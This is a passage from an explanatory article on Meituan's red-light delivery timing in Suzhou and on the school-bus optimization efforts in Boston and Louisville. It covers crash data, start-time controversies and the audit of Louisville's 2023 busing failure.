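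Meituan's delivery-time estimates included an average allowance for red lights, which couriers got whether they stopped or not. A courier who ran a light could use that time elsewhere. Couriers now get the extra time only if they wait, so running a light no longer helps them meet the deadline.

In the first month or so after the launch, couriers' red-light violations in urban Suzhou fell by 27.5 percent and crashes involving couriers fell by 12.4 percent, compared with an equally long period before it, according to police figures reported by CCTV News. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop in crashes. The whole city had about 1,130 courier crashes a month in the first half of 2026, so a 12.4 percent drop citywide would mean about 140 fewer, while two such months would typically differ by around 50 by chance.

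The new delivery timing may not have caused the whole improvement, because Suzhou's plan also included rewards for couriers without violations and reminders to rest after four hours. Couriers may have been more careful because they knew the police were watching the trial. The police also helped run the scheme they were evaluating. The reported figures don't show how many pedestrian injuries it prevented.

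An independent researcher could make a better comparison because Taobao Shangou joined only on August 17, and in other parts of Suzhou. For the first two weeks, Meituan's couriers had the new clock at the 1,100 junctions and Taobao Shangou's did not. If violations at those junctions fell much more among Meituan's couriers than among Taobao Shangou's, the clock would be the likely reason. Hospital records could show whether fewer pedestrians were hurt.

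Other measures seem to have reduced crashes without changing deadlines. In 2021, Suzhou's police and Meituan started sharing data to identify couriers who broke traffic laws and give them extra training. Over more than a year, crashes per million orders fell by 41 percent, according to Workers' Daily. That rate accounts for the number of deliveries, but pandemic restrictions may have contributed to the drop by reducing traffic.

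In neighboring Wuxi, 460 couriers' scooters now have special registration, and their riders need a license. Police recorded only three violations by these riders in three months. At Suzhou's rate, 460 couriers would have committed more than 200. Couriers willing to take a test are probably more careful than other couriers, and some of the scooters may have been registered late in the period, but the difference is large enough to justify a proper trial.

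The red-light clock works only when the courier has navigation switched on, and experienced couriers often don't need directions. It also doesn't add time for a slow kitchen or a locked gate, so couriers may still try to make up for those delays on the road.

It also does not change how couriers earn their money. CCTV News followed one in Wuxi who delivered 29 orders in about six hours, or one every 12 minutes. By skipping a dozen one-minute waits at red lights, he could fit in roughly one more order. Meituan pays bonuses for stopping at red lights, which totaled 70 million yuan in 2025 and averaged about 55 yuan per award. A courier who gained one extra 6-yuan order a day by running lights would earn more than the average award in ten days.

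## School bus optimizers in Boston and Louisville

Boston in 2017 and Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023 used optimizers to plan school bus routes and set each school's start time. Boston announced its new start times nine months in advance, and protests stopped the change just over two weeks later. Louisville put its plan into use, and on the first day some children got home at nearly 10 p.m.

### Why start times determine the number of buses

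One bus can serve several schools in a morning, but only if they start at different times. Planners call a group of schools with the same start time a tier.

Suppose a bus needs 40 minutes to collect the students of any one school and deliver them, then 15 minutes to reach the first stop of its next run. It can arrive up to 20 minutes before classes start, the window that *A Bounded Formulation for The School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) uses as an example. The bus can serve school j after school i only if

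s(j) − s(i) ≥ r + d − w

where s is a school's start time, r is the length of the run, d is the drive between runs and w is the window. In this case the two schools must start at least 35 minutes apart. For one bus to serve three schools, the first and last must start at least 90 minutes apart, because the bus can use the 20-minute window only once.

| Start times of the three schools | Buses needed |
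|---|---|
| 8:30, 8:30, 8:30 | 3 |
| 8:00, 8:30, 9:00 | 2 |
| 7:30, 8:30, 9:30 | 1 |

With a 40-minute drop-off window before classes, 70 minutes between the earliest and latest school start times would be enough, but some children would then wait 40 minutes for classes to begin.

Staggered start times let a district run far fewer buses. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, the audit that Louisville's school district commissioned after its busing failure, roughly estimates that 500 buses could carry about 65,000 students if elementary, middle and high schools started at different times. If every school started at the same time and the buses were no fuller, the district would need 1,500.

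### Boston's new routes

Boston's school district had more than 650 buses and spent about $120 million a year on them. In 2017 it held a competition for better routing software. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won.

*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes a program that assigns students to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes. This is a form of the vehicle routing problem that parcel companies solve, except that each bus goes on to serve another school, so the best routes for one school may be bad for the district. For example, a school might be able to use either four runs of 60 minutes or five runs of 35 minutes. Four runs seem cheaper when the school is considered alone. But if five buses finish serving earlier schools 40 minutes before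 this one starts, they can make the five short runs, while the four long runs would need four extra buses.

The 74 reported that the program took 30 minutes to do what had taken a team of ten about 3,000 hours. The district began using the program's routes in the summer of 2017 and cut its fleet by 7 percent. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), this eliminated close to 50 bus routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, or about 3 to 4 percent of the transport budget.

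People along the routes probably benefited too. The Regulatory Review gives a potential reduction of up to a million bus miles a year and 20,000 pounds of carbon dioxide a day. Over 180 school days, that works out to 3.6 pounds of carbon dioxide per mile, which is plausible for a diesel bus. The figures seem to come from the district and the MIT team, and there is no sign that outside researchers checked them.

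### A schedule for 125 schools

The district also asked the team to choose new start times. Its schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, and 73 percent of secondary students began by 8 a.m., which pediatricians consider too early for teenagers. A third of elementary students finished after 4 p.m., so some walked home in the dark.

In a survey, parents and staff most often preferred that school start between 8 and 8:30. Starting every school then would have required many more buses. Without more buses, starting high schools later meant starting other schools earlier.

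The program had to weigh teenagers' sleep, younger children's dismissal times, the needs of disabled students, racial equity and cost. The Boston Globe put the number of possible schedules at 1 followed by 120 zeros, roughly the number of ways to give each of 125 schools one of nine start times. No computer can check them all, and the schools can't be scheduled one at a time, because each school's start time affects which buses are free for the others.

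Under the resulting plan, the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27 to over 94 percent, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). The share of elementary students leaving after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33 to 15 percent. The new times could have saved up to $15 million a year, several times as much as the new routes.

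### Sixteen days in December

Boston's School Committee approved the policy on December 6, 2017, and families then learned their schools' new times. WBUR (2017) reported that the plan changed the times at 105 of the 125 schools. At 17 elementary schools, the start time moved by two hours or more. Some went from 9:30 to 7:15, so children would finish before 2 p.m.

Parents of young children objected that they would lose sleep and need more after-school care. Families with children at several schools faced as many as three bus schedules. Others worried that high school students would finish too late for jobs and activities. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, and about 200 opponents came to a committee meeting. Parents also protested at a Christmas-tree lighting, according to Universal Hub's *BPS cancels start-time changes*.

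The superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan as the most equitable for the whole system. The Boston branch of the NAACP called it "shameful" and argued, in a letter with other civil rights groups, that parents of color more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours and would struggle to pay for extra care. City council president Michelle Wu wanted to limit changes in any school's start time to one hour from one year to the next.

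Chang first paused the changes, then withdrew them on December 22. Chang explained that the plan had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules" than officials intended (Associated Press, 2017). The district kept the new bus routes.

### Privilege or missing costs

One explanation is that the program exposed an unfair schedule and the families who benefited from it fought to keep it. White students were the only racial group whose most common start time was between 8 and 9 a.m., with 39 percent starting then. Under the plan, about 54 percent of every major racial group would have started in that hour. MIT team members noticed that most critics at the committee meeting came from wealthier areas, and photos suggest most were white. Joichi Ito, an MIT professor, doubted that privileged families would voluntarily give up good start times, but thought people would have preferred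 the new schedule overall if they had understood its goals.

This explanation doesn't account for the NAACP's opposition. The equity analysis compared the start times different groups would get, but not how hard it would be for each family to adjust. A two-hour change may only inconvenience a parent who can work from home, but it may make a supermarket cashier lose a shift.

Childcare prices give a rough idea of the cost the calculation left out. Suppose a parent is away from 8:30 to 5:30. A child whose school day runs from 9:30 to 4:10 needs 2 hours and 20 minutes of care, and one whose school day runs from 7:15 to 1:55 needs 75 minutes more. A Boston YMCA charged over $700 a month to look after two children from 3:25 to 6 p.m., or about $6.80 per child per hour. At that rate, the extra care would cost about $170 a month per child.

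The $15 million in possible savings would pay for this childcare for about 8,800 children over a ten-month school year. The plan might therefore have saved more than it added to childcare bills, even before counting the benefits for teenagers. But the district would have received the savings while parents paid the bills. The estimate also leaves out lost wages and jobs.

The consultation didn't reveal these costs in time. The district held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, but it had not shown families how the changes would affect their own schedules. A parent could support more sleep for teenagers without knowing that, as a result, a 7-year-old would have to be at school by 7:15.

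The burdens the program left out and the late disclosure explain more of the opposition than privilege does, since they account for objections from both wealthy and poor families. Privilege may still have affected whose objections officials heard. Keeping start times stable also preserves an unequal schedule. The Regulatory Review points out that the team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, which would have made the schedule somewhat less equitable. Comparing the original plan with one that limited start-time changes to an hour would have shown the public how much equity would be lost.

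In QUEST's *Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017), a parents' group asked why people were blaming algorithms for political decisions. The question is fair, because officials had chosen the goals and could have asked for a limit on how far any school's start time moved.

### Louisville's first day of school

The Boston project led to a commercial product. Bertsimas's company, Dynamic Ideas, developed school transport software for other districts, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. In 2021 the company, under the name AlphaRoute, signed a contract with Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves about 93,000 students in and around Louisville.

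Louisville's main problem was a shortage of drivers. The district ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 routes and expected to have about 550 drivers in August. It was also introducing a plan that let students in western Louisville choose a school near home. Students already enrolled elsewhere could stay at their schools, so buses had to serve both the old and new school boundaries. Staff estimated that this would add at least 100 routes. Each driver would therefore have to do about 50% more work.

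AlphaRoute replaced two main tiers with three, at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, plus six smaller ones at other times between 8:00 and 10:40. Most drivers now had three runs each morning instead of two, so a delay on the first could make the other two late.

On the morning of August 9, 2023, 68 percent of recorded bus arrivals came after the starting bell. The share was 45 percent for schools starting at 7:40, 74 percent at 8:40 and 82 percent at 9:40. In the afternoon, 16 percent of buses arrived more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Some of the GPS records may be wrong, but the increase through the morning fits delays that build up from run to run. WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service* reported that some students got home at nearly 10 p.m. The district canceled more than a week of classes, according to Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023).

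### What the software, the data and the district contributed

Part of the delay was probably built into the timetable. AlphaRoute had sent the district a list of questions about how its buses should run. The district put question marks after several answers, apparently because its representative wasn't sure, and AlphaRoute then noted tighter figures:

| Planning assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
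|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | 60 seconds? | 30 seconds |
| Extra time per student | 10 seconds? | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the first bell | 15–20 minutes? | 5 minutes |

On a run with 15 stops and 60 students, boarding would take 25 minutes by the district's guesses and 12.5 by AlphaRoute's figures. If the district's guesses were right, a bus scheduled with AlphaRoute's figures would fall 12.5 minutes behind on every such run and be 37.5 minutes behind after three.

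Prismatic Services also found errors in the routes. The routes largely left out two schools and had no stops for about 1,500 students who were staying at their old schools. Some stops required children to cross wide roads without a crosswalk, and some directions sent buses into Indiana and back.

AlphaRoute blamed the delays on about 5,000 stops that the district had added to the company's plan without adjusting the travel times. But the auditors' estimates of the stops needed to correct omissions and other flaws in that plan add up to about 5,000. If those estimates are right, nearly all the added stops corrected flaws in the plan. The estimates are rough, however, and neither the company nor the district could explain exactly why staff had added each stop.

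Poor data and late school assignments made the problem harder. The district planned seats for about 62,700 eligible students, but drivers later counted only about 51,000 on the morning buses. One district leader admitted relying on "gut feeling" about how many would ride. With reliable counts, planners could have assigned more students to each bus and used fewer runs. School assignments came late because the district approved more than half of its school-choice applications between May and August.

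AlphaRoute and the auditors disagree about who made the routes late. The company told Louisville Public Media (2024) that it had delivered a final plan in May, and that the district then asked for a new one but didn't supply the student data until mid-June. The auditors replied that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking bus stops. The final routes arrived on July 17, about three weeks before school started.

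The district had several chances to avoid the failure. It dropped a plan to try new times at a few schools in 2022. It excluded its own transportation director from the planning, although he had asked to take part. It hired AlphaRoute without competitive bidding. There is no sign that it checked references, and it missed similar problems in Cincinnati and Columbus. Leaders opened the schools even though, days earlier, they had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

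Louisville officials, like those in Boston, had presented general goals without enough detail about the consequences. According to Louisville Public Media, the auditors wrote that treating new start times as an unavoidable result of the school-choice plan had deprived the board and public of "the right to make a considered decision". The local NAACP made a similar complaint.

The district bears more of the blame for what happened on August 9, even if AlphaRoute's routes were as bad as the auditors found, because only the district could have delayed the launch. Superintendent Marty Pollio accepted most of the findings but called some conclusions inaccurate, according to WHAS11.

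The target of about 550 buses might have been possible. Anne Arundel County in Maryland has about as many eligible students in a larger area and uses 519 buses with three start times. The county based its plan on counts of actual riders.

### Louisville since 2023

In 2024 Louisville stopped providing buses for its magnet schools, which offer specialized programs and draw students from across the district. Board member James Craig said the district didn't have enough people to transport every student who wanted a ride, WHAS11 reported.

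This reduced the number of runs but shifted the cost of transport to families. It may also have added to traffic near the schools. If 30 cars replace one bus, and each drives to school and back every morning and afternoon, they make 120 one-way trips a day.

WDRB reported that the district planned to introduce another routing program, Traversa, throughout its system in 2026–27. Smaller problems continued in August 2026. A new bus-tracking app confused some parents on the first day of school (Essex, *JCPS parents face first-day frustrations with new bus tracking app*). Later that month, the district blamed a mapping error for moving a sixth grader's stop to an unsafe road. It moved the stop back within a day of a news report (Schanie, *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*).

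Rehearsals can catch some of these mistakes before children are on board. Kentucky drivers practiced 640 routes before the 2026–27 school year (Acevedo, 2026, *Kentucky School Bus Drivers Rehearse 640 Routes Ahead of New School Year*). In 2023, Louisville's drivers got no more practice time than usual, although their route sheets had grown from about 12 pages to more than 30.

### Families who don't use the bus

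A parent is a customer of the school bus service, but counts as a third party when it comes to work missed because a child's bus is late.

Students who walk or get a ride from their parents are more clearly third parties. In Louisville they made up about 45 percent of enrollment, or some 42,000 students. When a school changes its hours so that a bus can serve another school first, these students have to follow the new timetable even though they don't ride the bus. Some benefit, such as teenagers who can sleep longer, but others have to get up earlier so that the district needs fewer drivers.

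These families had more influence than residents of Leonia had over Waze, because the organization running the buses also ran their schools and answered to the public. In Boston, they used it to stop the plan before it harmed anyone, but stopping the plan also ended the chance of later start times for most teenagers.

People living along the bus routes had no comparable role, though they got more bus traffic. Louisville's school district managed with fewer drivers, but its buses drove 45 percent more miles in December 2023 than a year earlier, or about 19,500 extra miles per school day. The auditors thought the main reasons were probably that fewer children changed buses at shared depots and that most buses no longer followed the same routes in the morning and afternoon. AlphaRoute had expected separate afternoon routes to reduce the number of buses by 10 percent.
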